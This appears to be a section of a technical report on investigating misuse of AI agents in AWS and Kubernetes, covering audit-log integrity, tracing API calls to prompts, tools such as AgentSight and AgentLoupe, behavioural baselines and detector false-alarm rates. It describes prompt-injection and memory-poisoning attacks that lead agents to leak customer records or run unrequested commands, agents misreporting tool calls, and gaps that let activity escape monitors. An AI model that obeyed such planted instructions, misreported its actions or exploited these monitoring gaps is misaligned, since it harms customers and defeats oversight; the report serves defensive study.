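Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. If a container runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, escaping the container no longer gives direct access to the host. But a sensor on the host's kernel can't observe the agent's system calls directly, because the virtual machine's kernel handles them. The company can put a sensor inside the virtual machine, where it again shares a kernel with the agent, or use events from the isolation software if that software provides them.

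Sending events to another system as soon as they occur limits the damage from tampering. An intruder who takes over the machine at 10:00 can't use it to rewrite events that left at 09:59. The company can also investigate when a sensor stops sending events, though many of these gaps will be harmless because machines in a Kubernetes cluster come and go. In July 2026, GuardDuty's runtime sensor gained three detections for changes to sensitive files, including system logs, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds sensitive file modification threat detections* (2026). These may reveal an attempt to edit a local log if the sensor is still working.

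AWS is applying a similar separation to the rules agents must follow. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports on Greenlight, a service in preview that AWS announced in December 2026. According to AWS, Greenlight enforces rules outside the agent's execution environment so that the agent cannot bypass them.

### Protecting the audit log

The main danger to CloudTrail's files is an intruder with administrator rights in the AWS account. In many accounts, those rights would be enough to stop a trail and delete its files. The intruders Brucato and Clark studied had such rights within eight minutes.

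CloudTrail's log-file validation can reveal changes to the files:

1. CloudTrail calculates a hash of each log file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Every hour it writes a digest file that lists the hashes of that hour's log files, and signs it with a private key that AWS holds.
3. Each digest also includes the signature of the one before it, so that the digests form a chain.
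4. An investigator recalculates the hashes and checks the signatures.

If an intruder removed the record of one read from a log file, the file's hash would no longer match. If they deleted the whole file, the digest would still list it, and deleting the digest would leave a break in the chain. Validation can't prevent deletion or restore missing records, and someone has to run it. It also doesn't test whether logging was complete, so a set of files can pass even if the company never turned on data events.

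The company can protect the log files by having CloudTrail deliver them to a bucket in a separate AWS account with different administrators. An intruder who controls the support agent's account then has no automatic right to delete them. S3 can also be set to block deletion for a fixed period. If an administrator uses the same laptop for both accounts, though, its theft could expose both.

The intruder could still stop the trail, but stopping it is a management event, so the Event history keeps a record that the intruder can't edit. The same is true if the intruder changes the trail's settings so that it no longer records reads of the customer bucket. Companies rarely have a good reason to do either, so both deserve an alert.

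GuardDuty has some protection against such changes because it doesn't depend on the customer's own logs. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* explains that GuardDuty receives a separate copy of EC2 flow log data. For AI Protection, it receives CloudTrail data events through a channel whose settings the account owner can't change. These streams let detection continue after someone turns off the company's logs, but they don't give investigators a full copy of the missing records. GuardDuty can also report when someone disables Bedrock's model invocation logging.

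A company that runs its own Kubernetes has to arrange comparable protection for the API server's audit log. The API server often writes this log to a file on its own machine, where an intruder with full control of the machine can edit it. Copying each event to a separate system as it is logged protects the events already copied, but the intruder may still be able to change what the server logs later.

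## Linking an API call to a process and to the agent's instructions

Even complete, untampered logs can leave an investigator guessing, because they come from separate systems. CloudTrail might have a read of customer 20817's file at 09:14:22, a runtime sensor might have a Python process running at that moment, and a third store might have the ticket that the agent was working on. Attribution means showing that these records belong together. It takes two links:

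- one from the API request to the pod and process that sent it
- one from that process to the model exchange (a prompt and its response) that led to the request.

A company can have one link without the other. For instance, it may be able to prove which pod read the file but not which of the day's 1,000 tickets the pod was handling.

### From an AWS request to a pod

All five pods of the support agent share SupportAgentRole, but each obtains its own temporary credentials. By default, EKS Pod Identity attaches six session tags to these credentials. According to AWS, the tags contain the cluster's name and full AWS identifier, the namespace (a named division of the cluster), the service account, and the pod's name and unique ID.

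Because CloudTrail logs the tags when the pod assumes the role, and not with every read, the investigator has to find that earlier record first. Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), by a company that sells cloud security services, explains how:

1. Take the access key ID from the record of the read. This ID is the non-secret part of the temporary credentials.
2. Search CloudTrail for the AssumeRole event that issued the same access key ID.
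3. Read the pod's name, namespace, service account and cluster from the tags in that event.

For the read of customer 20817's file, the matching records might look like this (the values are fictional):

| Record | Time | Relevant contents |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail: GetObject | 09:14:22 | File customer-20817.json, access key ID ending in 7QX |
| CloudTrail: AssumeRole | 08:50:03 | Access key ID ending in 7QX, pod support-agent-3 |
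| Runtime sensor | 09:14:22 | python3 in support-agent-3 has a connection open to S3 |

Whether an investigator can trace an API call to a specific pod depends on how the pod gets its credentials. With an older AWS method, IAM Roles for Service Accounts, Mitiga could recover only the service account and namespace. All five support pods share a service account, so the investigator would learn only that one of them had read the file.

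AWS warns that the access key ID may also be missing or blank in CloudTrail logs for security reasons. Investigators can then use the session's name and creation date instead. In an example from Datadog Security Labs, the session name consists of the cluster's name, a shortened pod name and some extra characters. Shortening removes the end of the pod name, which is usually the only part that differs between copies of the same pod in Kubernetes.

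Pod Identity lets a company attach a session policy, which narrows a pod's permissions below those of its role, but AWS requires the company to turn off session tags to use one. Without those tags, the pods are harder to tell apart in the log. Pod Identity also can't add custom tags, such as a ticket number. To add them, the company needs a separate program that requests credentials for each ticket.

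Even when the tags are present, they identify only a set of credentials, because AWS applies them to any request made with the session's credentials, wherever it comes from. In case 3, the thief's 300 reads would be traced to support-agent-3, although that pod sent none of them. The company could learn from this whose credentials leaked, but an investigator who concluded that the agent had read the files would be wrong. Pod Identity's tags also carry over if the thief uses the credentials to switch to another role, so the later session can still be traced to the same pod.

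CloudTrail doesn't record which process sent a request, so the investigator has to check which programs in the pod had a connection to S3 at the time. If only the agent's main process did, the link is fairly secure. If a script also had a connection open, the timestamps may not show which of the two read the file, because programs often reuse a connection for many requests.

### Agents that use other identities

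The pod's name is less helpful when the agent acts through another service. For example, an agent that uses AgentCore Gateway sends its tool calls to the gateway, which has its own role. Tracing the resulting request back may then lead to the gateway instead of the agent's pod.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, since agents that share a service account are hard to tell apart. If one agent assumes another's role, AWS advises including the first agent's identifier in the session name, because otherwise the log may not show which agent delegated the work.

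AWS's AgentCore Identity can also issue a token that names both the agent and the user it is acting for. Services that receive this token can check the user's rights and log the user's name. According to AWS, companies' self-run servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, do not automatically mark requests as coming from an AI agent. Companies therefore have to change the server code to add session tags.

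### Elastic's laboratory test

Requests to the Kubernetes API need a different method, and Elastic used the attack it staged on its own EKS cluster to demonstrate one. Its audit log and runtime events both included the cluster, the namespace and the time. An investigator can therefore restrict the search to one namespace and a period of, typically, 15 to 60 minutes, and then match the records by pod name. Elastic describes two ways of doing this:

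| | Match on the calling pod | Match on the service account |
|---|---|---|
| Field in the audit log | `user.extra.authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name` | `objectRef.name`, where the object is a pod |
| Field in the runtime events | `orchestrator.resource.name` | `orchestrator.resource.name` and `orchestrator.namespace` |
| Result | The pod that made the request | The pods that the account created or ran commands in |
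| Main weakness | Some requests have no calling pod's name | Several accounts may have used the same pod |

Matching on the calling pod is more precise. When a program inside a pod uses the token that Kubernetes tied to that pod, the audit event often includes the pod's name. Elastic has a ready-made rule that uses this name to raise an alert when a program opens the service account's token or certificate file and the same pod sends a request to the API server within 60 seconds. The rule covers only interactive programs, so it could miss an agent whose shell tool runs commands without a terminal.

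In the test, the audit events recorded the compromised service account but not the pod making the calls, so Elastic's researchers listed everything the account had done, collected the names of the pods it had acted on, and searched the runtime events for those pods. This led them to two pods, the one where the attack began and one the attacker created to try to reach the host machine.

The list contains pods that the account acted *on*, which may not include the pod that sent the requests. For example, if a compromised pod read 50 secrets but never acted on another pod, the list would be empty. If two accounts ran commands in the same pod, the runtime events would show what happened there but not which account was responsible.

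Only the audit log showed the nsenter and chroot commands and the new pod's access to the host's files. The read of the token file appeared only in the runtime events. These events also showed curl contacting the cloud's metadata service from the new pod, a common way to look for the machine's credentials.

Elastic also warns that the two sources identify users differently, which can mislead anyone searching both at once. The audit log gives the name of the Kubernetes service account, while the runtime events give a numeric Linux user ID, such as 0 for root. Searching the runtime events for the service account's name would therefore find nothing.

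The test shows that both sources can be necessary, but it was a single attack on Elastic's own cluster, and Elastic gives no error rate for either match. The test also involved only the Kubernetes API, so it doesn't cover the support agent's reads from S3.

### The semantic gap and agent traces

Suppose an investigator knows that the agent's main process in support-agent-3 read the file but doesn't know why. Zheng and colleagues point out that the system calls of an agent writing a data-analysis script can look the same as those of a compromised agent writing a malicious one. They call the distance between an agent's purpose and its low-level actions the semantic gap.

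An agent trace can help link an API call to the agent's instructions because it can include the prompts and the model's responses. A trace usually consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call. Spans from the same task share an identifier, so an investigator can list everything the agent's software recorded for that task.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for these spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call's span after the operation and the model. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, says the conventions also cover agent operations such as planning and tool execution. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, with no date for a stable version. Field names may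 change, so a saved search could stop working after a software update.

By default, a trace may contain no prompts at all. TrueFoundry describes the recording of content as opt-in. The difference is large in case 1. Suppose ticket 4417 contains a planted instruction, and the agent fetches 300 records with one tool call each:

| Step | Without content | With content |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model, the duration and the number of tokens | The ticket, including the planted instruction |
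| 300 tool calls | The tool's name, 300 times | Which customers' records the agent fetched, and their contents |
| Next model call | A jump of about 75,000 input tokens, if the records total 300 KB | The records in the prompt, and the reply that the model wrote |
| Tool call that sends the reply | The tool's name and whether it succeeded | The recipient and the text |

Even without content, the trace shows that the agent made 300 tool calls on a ticket that would normally need about four. The trace groups activity by task, so the company can count calls per ticket without issuing separate credentials for each one. But if one tool call could fetch all 300 records, the count would look normal, and the only clue would be the jump in tokens.

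Traces from the agent's own software have gaps. The software records the call to a shell tool but may not record what the shell does next. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which proposes a kernel-level tracker for agents, warns that such traces can miss activity from scripts, direct system calls and background child processes.

### Joining prompts to system events

Zheng and colleagues built a tool, AgentSight, that collects the model's text and the kernel's events together, from outside the agent's code. It works in four steps:

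1. An eBPF program attaches to the functions that the agent's encryption library uses to send and receive data. It copies prompts before encryption and responses after decryption.
2. A second eBPF program records the programs, files and connections that the agent and its descendants open. It filters out other processes in the kernel.
3. An ordinary program joins the two streams.
4. A second language model reads the joined trace and gives an assessment, with a confidence score.

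The third step relies on three signals. The first is process lineage, which connects an action to the agent through its parent processes. The tool also looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the response and a system call.

In case 2, the agent's code started a shell at 09:31:07.911. If the model's response with the curl command arrived at 09:31:07.650, the shell started 261 milliseconds later. It was a child of the agent and had the same command in its arguments, so all three signals link the shell to that response. The agent had written /tmp/batch.json 446 milliseconds before the response, so that write must belong to an earlier exchange.

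Zheng and colleagues overstate the evidence when they claim that the signals together "definitively" establish cause. If a person takes two minutes to approve the command, it falls outside the time window. If the model asks the agent to run a script from an earlier session, the outside host may not appear in the response. An agent that handles several tickets at once may receive two responses within the same half second. The lineage would still identify the agent, but not necessarily the right ticket.

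AgentSight slowed a coding agent by an average of 2.9% in a small test. Zheng and colleagues had the agent, Claude Code, perform three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, the average time rose by 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code (1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds) and 0.4% for compiling. With only three runs of each, some of these differences could be due to chance.

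The security evidence is thinner because the team ran only one prompt-injection test, in which a coding agent sent out a list of user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from the agent's first visit to the malicious page to the transfer of the file. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score. AgentSight can therefore reconstruct such an attack, but one test isn't enough to estimate how often it would do so, or how often the second model would wrongly flag a harmless agent.

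Merging may also leave the record too long for a person to read. In another case study, six coding agents worked on one project, and 3,153 events remained after merging.

### Keeping the link when the action comes later

An agent can also schedule code to run after it exits. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the hourly jobs of cron, Linux's scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. AgentSight's process tree would miss this because the script's parent is cron, not the agent, and its time window would miss it because the model's response is an hour old.

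Their tool, AgentLoupe, copies the model's text from the encryption library too, but it attaches labels to whatever the agent touches:

- When the agent sends a new prompt, code in the kernel gives the sending thread a numbered label.
- New processes inherit the label from their parent.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
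- Network sockets (the endpoints of connections) can carry labels in the same way.

When cron runs the script, the new process therefore gets the label of the prompt that led the agent to write the script. The investigator can trace the connection back to that prompt without guessing from the timing.

If every process that opened a labelled file passed the label on indefinitely, much of the machine's activity could be linked to a single prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also stops labels from crossing between sessions, but records that a connection existed.

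Passing on the labels takes extra work. Bao and colleagues compared completion times on three tasks, averaging five runs of each, and found the following increases over running without any monitoring:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing on labels | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

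AgentSight's mean overhead was again 2.9% on a different machine. The compiler's measured overhead was −0.1%, but monitoring can't have sped it up, so differences of a few tenths of a percent are probably noise.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, the cron job, AgentLoupe logged 165 entries over five model exchanges and linked the later connection to the original request. In the second, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for standing instructions. A later session read the file and, in response to an ordinary request, ran a command the user had not asked for. AgentLoupe logged 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

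The second attack resembles the lasting instruction that Mandiant's testers planted in a user's profile. AgentLoupe's labels could help an investigator find the session in which someone planted such an instruction, but only if the profile is a file on the same machine, because AgentLoupe keeps the labels in that machine's kernel. They would not follow an instruction that the agent saves to S3 and another pod reads later.

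Bao and colleagues say that AgentLoupe's labelling errors, both false links and missed ones, "remain unquantified". They leave a direct comparison with other tools on such attacks to future work. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks is convincing, but they infer it from the tool's design rather than from a test.

False links could be a problem for the support agent. If it keeps its notes on all customers in one file, and reads and adds to that file on every ticket, the file will link nearly every ticket to earlier ones, so a link between two tickets will mean very little.

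### From the trace to an intention

Even when an API call is correctly linked to a prompt, the prompt may not reveal why someone made the request. An employee could use the same words to ask for the records of every customer in Leeds whether they were preparing a mailing or stealing a customer list. The trace can also contain lies. In the Mandiant test, the testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and a reviewer who read only the trace might have believed it too.

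Linking an action to a prompt doesn't identify which sentence caused it, because the prompt may include the ticket, the agent's notes and a dozen documents. To test a suspicious sentence, the investigator could rerun the agent with invented records, with and without that sentence. Each version would need repeated runs, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the agent leaked the records in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence would be a very likely cause.

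The model's own explanation is less reliable than the rest of the trace. An explanation such as "I need these records to verify the customer's address" is plausible but may omit what actually influenced the model. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, argues in Help Net Security that an agent can misreport a tool call, so its account is useful context but "not evidence". His argument is sound, although Sysdig has a commercial interest in it because it sells a product that records the agent's actions separately.

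This applies to some parts of a trace more than others. If a tool outside the agent records a ticket's text, an instruction planted in the ticket is good evidence of what went into the model, regardless of the model's later output about it. A tool call is good evidence of what the model requested, but not that the request succeeded, so investigators should check it against runtime events or CloudTrail before relying on it.

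### Prompts as a second store of customer data

A company that records prompts makes another copy of the customer data in them. One record can appear in several prompts because the agent's loop resends earlier results to the model. If each of the support agent's 4,000 daily records appears in five prompts, the trace store gains 20,000 copies a day, or 1.8 million over 90 days.

Anyone who can read the traces can read those records without sending a request to the customer bucket. A leak from the trace store would not appear in the bucket's log, even if data events were on. The company needs to restrict and log access to the traces, and delete them when it no longer needs them. AgentSight and AgentLoupe create the same problem because they copy the text before encryption.

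OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of the conventions, says that software that records prompts must let users turn off the recording, partly because prompts can contain personal data. A company can also compromise by replacing each customer's record with the customer's number. An investigator could then still see that a reply to one customer drew on the records of 300 others. But the company can't safely remove everything except the numbers, because a short summary of those records might not contain any, and planted instructions could be anywhere in the text.

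### What the agent trace shows in each case

The table assumes that the agent's own software records the trace, with content, and that nobody has altered it.

| Case | The agent trace |
|---|---|
| 1: Ordinary output | Distinguishable, if the reviewer knows what the recipient may see |
| 2: New program and unfamiliar host | Distinguishable if the tool call contains the command; the connection itself is unrecorded |
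| 3: Credentials used elsewhere | The exposure of the credentials may be distinguishable; their later use is unrecorded |

The trace is most useful in case 1, where CloudTrail and the runtime events usually look ordinary. It contains the 300 records, the reply and the recipient in one place. It can also help identify the cause, because a planted instruction, a dishonest employee's request and an unprompted mistake by the model would look different in the text. The reviewer still has to find out elsewhere who is allowed to see which records. A leak to a file in an approved repository is harder to judge, because the trace may contain the file's location but not the list of people who can open it.

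In case 2, whether the trace contains the outside host's name depends on how the agent starts the new program. If the model asks the shell tool to run curl with the host in the command, the trace contains the name. If the agent runs a script from a software package it downloaded, the trace may contain only the command that started the script, which could look like any other installation. The runtime events would still show the connection, and AgentSight or AgentLoupe could link it to the prompt.

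The trace doesn't record the reads in case 3, because the thief's program doesn't use the agent's model or tools. If the agent printed its credentials in a reply, the trace may show when and to whom. But if another program in the pod copied the token file, the trace may not show the theft either.

That absence can help detect misuse. AWS gives each request an ID, records it in CloudTrail, and returns it to the program that made the request. If the agent's tools save these IDs in the trace, the company can match every legitimate read of the customer bucket to a tool call. The thief's 300 reads would be in CloudTrail with no matching tool call, even if they came from the company's own network. The same check would flag a script in the pod that read the bucket directly. It would also produce false alarms whenever the agent's software lost part of a trace.

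## Baselines, false alarms and the meaning of abnormal behaviour

A company whose support agent handles 1,000 tickets a day can't have someone read every trace, so it needs software to pick out the few sessions a person should review. One common method compares each session with a baseline, a description of the workload's usual behaviour. But an agent's behaviour may be too varied to describe this way, and even an accurate baseline leads to many false alarms when misuse is rare.

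### From system calls to container profiles

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built baselines for ordinary programs such as sendmail, which delivers email. They recorded a program's system calls during normal work and noted, for each call, which calls came one, two and three places later. Their worked example uses this sequence:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

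The profile's entries for the first two calls are:

| Call | Next call | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read or getrlimit | mmap | mmap or close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |

Suppose in a later run the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". The new sequence contains four pairs that the profile lacks, such as an "open" two places after a "read". A sequence of this length has 18 pairs, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%.

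To build the real profile of sendmail, the researchers sent 112 test messages covering as many kinds of normal mail as they could think of. The program made over 1.5 million system calls, but the profile had only about 1,500 entries. When they staged successful attacks, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the system-call sequences were abnormal. They had added to the profile until the harmless messages caused no mismatches, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms a busy mail server would produce.

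These profiles leave out the arguments of each call, so they record that a program opened a file but not which one. Reading the wrong customer's file therefore looks the same as reading the right one. Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, which is close to case 3.

Current tools build similar profiles for containers. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) runs a container many times with different settings and workloads, and uses eBPF to record its system calls and the special privileges it uses. Varying the conditions revealed an average of 16.5% more system calls in the 15 containers where it helped most. For example, the database Redis made three extra calls during ordinary reads and writes. A profile made while Redis was idle would have lacked them, and blocking them would have stopped Redis from saving its data.

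BEACON produces a list of the system calls the kernel should allow, and the kernel blocks any others instead of raising an alarm. This can protect the host machine from a container that tries unusual ones. It would do little about the leak in case 2, because curl opens files and connections with much the same calls as the agent's own program. Kang and colleagues exclude general-purpose images, such as plain Ubuntu or Python, because these aren't meant for one job, and a coding agent's container can be nearly as general.

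### The case against baselines for agents

Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, calls baselines for AI agents a "category error". ARMO, where he works, sells a different approach. He gives several reasons:

- One prompt may lead to a single database lookup, and the next to three calls to outside services and a new program.
- The hosts an agent contacts depend on the prompt and on which tools it has.
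- Companies keep changing an agent's model, instructions and tools, and each change alters what is normal.
- Pods don't last long enough for software to learn their habits. The Kubernetes security tool Kubescape observes a workload for 24 hours by default, while a pod in his example lives for four.

Agents that write their own code are also hard to baseline. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to suit many programs because most code is static, with system calls at fixed places, but an agent that writes a new script for each task has no such fixed places. They also warned that variety can defeat the method completely, because if every possible sequence of calls occurs in normal work, none can be abnormal. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a paper on how agents use a machine's resources, gives an example of such variety in coding agents that start separate processes for each tool call, from a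 simple file read to a compiler that takes gigabytes of memory.

The argument about short-lived pods is weaker, because it applies only if the company keeps a separate profile for each pod. ARMO's own product attaches the profile to the Deployment, the Kubernetes object that manages a set of identical pods. If the support agent always has five pods and each lives four hours, the company runs 30 pods a day. No pod reaches 24 hours, but after one day the Deployment's profile contains 24 hours of observations from five pods at a time.

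Ben Naim's remedy is therefore also a baseline. In his main example, a support agent reads a table of personal data that it has never used and sends the results to an unfamiliar host. He says anomaly scores would miss this because the agent reads databases and sends data all the time, but that is true only if the baseline records just the type of action. His solution works because the Deployment has weeks of history in which neither the table nor the host appears. He also claims it works from the first system call in a new Deployment, which would have no such history.

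Updates complicate baselines because they can change how a pod behaves. To address this, ARMO records which model, tools and software each pod actually ran, so that analysts can connect a change in behaviour to a new version. This helps explain the change but doesn't prove that it is harmless, since a compromised model or tool could arrive in the same update.

### What stays the same when commands vary

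An agent's commands can vary a lot while other parts of its behaviour hardly change. The table compares the support agent with a typical coding agent.

| What a baseline could describe | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it starts | None, or the same few | Different ones for each task |
| Hosts it contacts | S3, the model provider and the mail system | The same kinds of services, plus sources of packages |
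| Credentials | The pod's role, used from known addresses | The pod's role, used from known addresses |
| Data it reads | One bucket, with different files each day | The repositories for its current tasks |
| Recipients of its output | A different customer on each ticket | Usually the same repositories |

A company can build its baseline from the rows that are stable for its own agent. Credentials are stable for both of these agents, and programs are stable for the support agent.

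Podala Narasimha proposes this kind of baseline for the Kubernetes audit log. It would raise an alert when an agent's identity uses a new verb, acts in a new namespace or makes requests at an abnormal rate. For example, if an agent that investigates outages had only ever read logs, its first request to delete a pod would raise an alert. He also suggests watching for a sudden rise in refused tool calls, which could mean that an injected instruction is making the agent try things it isn't allowed to do. He gives no test results for either method.

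Some agents also have regular routines. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that finds recurring groups of steps in an agent's traces and checks whether new traces meet the conditions for those steps. On its own benchmark, the system did better than five general language models. One agent in the test sorted patients for a clinic, a job with a fairly fixed procedure, so the result may not carry over to an agent that investigates a different problem every day.

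The argument that destinations stay stable works for case 2, where the host is new. In case 1, only the recipient could reveal the leak, and a support agent writes to new recipients all day. Leong (2026) tested a recipient check in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* and found that it flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses.

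A better check for the support agent would test whether the recipient is the customer whose records the agent just read. It would use the ticket and the customer database rather than the agent's past behaviour.

### Detectors tested on agents' tool calls

Two recent studies measure how well software can detect attacks in records of an agent's tool calls. Neither uses cloud audit logs such as CloudTrail, so their figures don't directly measure how well detectors work on those logs.

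*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors given only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, with detectors also given the text of the calls and responses. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. On the main dataset, one type of detector had an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata alone and 0.917 when the text was added.

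The metadata detector initially scored 0.898 because Zavrak divided the sessions at random between training and testing. The same tasks appeared in both halves, so the detector could memorise which tools each task used. Its score fell to 0.64 when the test contained only new tasks. A company could make the same mistake by testing a product on last month's sessions.

The best detector for this dataset used text, scored 0.975 and caught 92.7% of attacks, but it flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the detectors that used text flagged between 21% and 31% of harmless sessions. All attacks in the main dataset targeted one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

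These detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks, which most companies don't have. Zavrak also tried training a detector on harmless sessions before giving it labelled examples. This is closer to a baseline, but it didn't reliably help.

Leong studied attacks that plant text in an agent's memory, such as a false company rule that every email must include an outside auditor. The agent later looks up the rule and sends data to the attacker. In the 289 successful attacks where the agent had to make a logged tool call to get the planted text, the lookup always came before the transfer, so it seems like an ideal warning sign.

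But harmless agents also look things up before they send emails. The pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions in a test of 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. Leong had recommended the pattern as a first filter but has withdrawn the recommendation. The pattern also disappears if the agent's software adds memories to the prompt automatically, without a logged tool call.

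Leong's classifier for this pattern had an AUROC of 0.99 for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones. A security team has to distinguish attacks from ordinary work, which this score does not measure.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which one is harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it produces:

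- Real alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real (0.9 out of 100.9). If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours a day.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, then:

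share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A better detection rate hardly helps here. Catching every harmful session would only raise the share of real alarms from 0.89% to 0.99%. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% |

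Zavrak's best detector, with its false-alarm rate of 7.1%, would produce about 710 false alarms a day at this company.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that people tend to judge an alarm on a computer network by the accuracy of the detector and forget the base rate, which is how often the thing it looks for happens. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

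The other limit is how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. A security team could therefore ignore a detector that is nominally 99% accurate if half or more of its alarms are false.

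The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of harmful sessions, which few companies know. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful instead of one, the same detector would catch 90 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be real. A company can therefore run a noisy detector only where misuse is more likely, for example on sessions that read decoy records or contacted a new host.

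### Snowflake's review of flagged sessions

Snowflake has published a rare count of what its detector's alarms turned out to be. Its reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's own use of agents. For each session, they looked at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
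| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all the unresolved cases were real, the total would be only 49 of the 610 sessions (8%). Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting or reviewing a system's defences. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were attempts that other controls had blocked.

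The review measures precision, the share of flagged sessions that deserved the flag. It doesn't measure how much misuse the detector missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged sessions. Snowflake says that the figures don't represent accuracy in production, since the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The company is also preparing to sell the detector, which could bias its reporting, although a 92% rate of false alarms is unfavourable to the product.

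Snowflake also cites 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models, which is hard to interpret without the base rate. In the example with one harmful session in 10,000, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

### Judging a whole session in two stages

The detector uses language models to read an agent's trace as an ordered sequence. Snowflake describes two stages:

1. A small, cheap model screens every session and dismisses those that look harmless.
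2. A more capable model examines the rest with extra context, such as the user's role and what that user is authorised to do.

Each stage outputs a decision, the supporting evidence, a short reason and a confidence score. The first stage is mainly there to save money, but adding a second can also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the first stage is the detector in the example above, which raises 0.9 real and 100 false alarms a day. If the second stage keeps 90% of the real alarms and filters out 99% of the false ones, about 0.8 real alarms and one false alarm remain each day. Nearly half the alarms would then be real, although the two stages together would catch only 81% of harmful sessions.

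This calculation assumes that the second stage doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two language models reading the same text may well misjudge it in the same way, so the extra context matters very much. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's defences, the detector first found risky activity by every tester, but it sent no alerts once it took account of what they had permission to test.

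The order of the actions matters because most of them mean little separately. An agent that lists its own permissions is doing ordinary troubleshooting if an engineer has just asked why a report failed to load and the agent then explains which permission is missing. The same action looks more suspicious if a customer asked about a refund and the agent lists its permissions, tries to access a bucket of payment details, is refused and then tries another role. According to Snowflake's review, reading the sequence showed who had started the activity, whether it stayed within its authorised limits and whether it had any real effect.

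Leong's results show that the order of operations alone isn't enough, because the detector had no information about what the operations meant. Snowflake's reviewers also had the request, the results and the authorisation.

Privacy protection can make this harder. Snowflake removes access keys and user identities before a model reads the trace. Deleting every name would prevent the model from recognising the leak in case 1, but Snowflake's review describes aliases that apply within a session. If the aliases cover customers as well as staff, the model could still recognise the leak.

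In regular use at Snowflake, the detector processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36, which a small team could review. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a set of notes on a talk by Salesforce security staff, describes a system that checks about 1.8 million prompts a day for unusual behaviour and produces fewer than 30 alerts, an even lower rate. Both figures suggest that the number of alarms can be kept manageable at large scale, but any detector can achieve this by ignoring more activity, and neither source reports how much misuse goes undetected.

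To look for missed cases in its trial on engineering staff's sessions, Snowflake had three language models independently review every trace, including those the detector had dismissed, and people examined the traces on which the models disagreed. This is better than checking only the alarms, but it would still miss a leak that all three models classified as harmless. Snowflake doesn't publish a miss rate.

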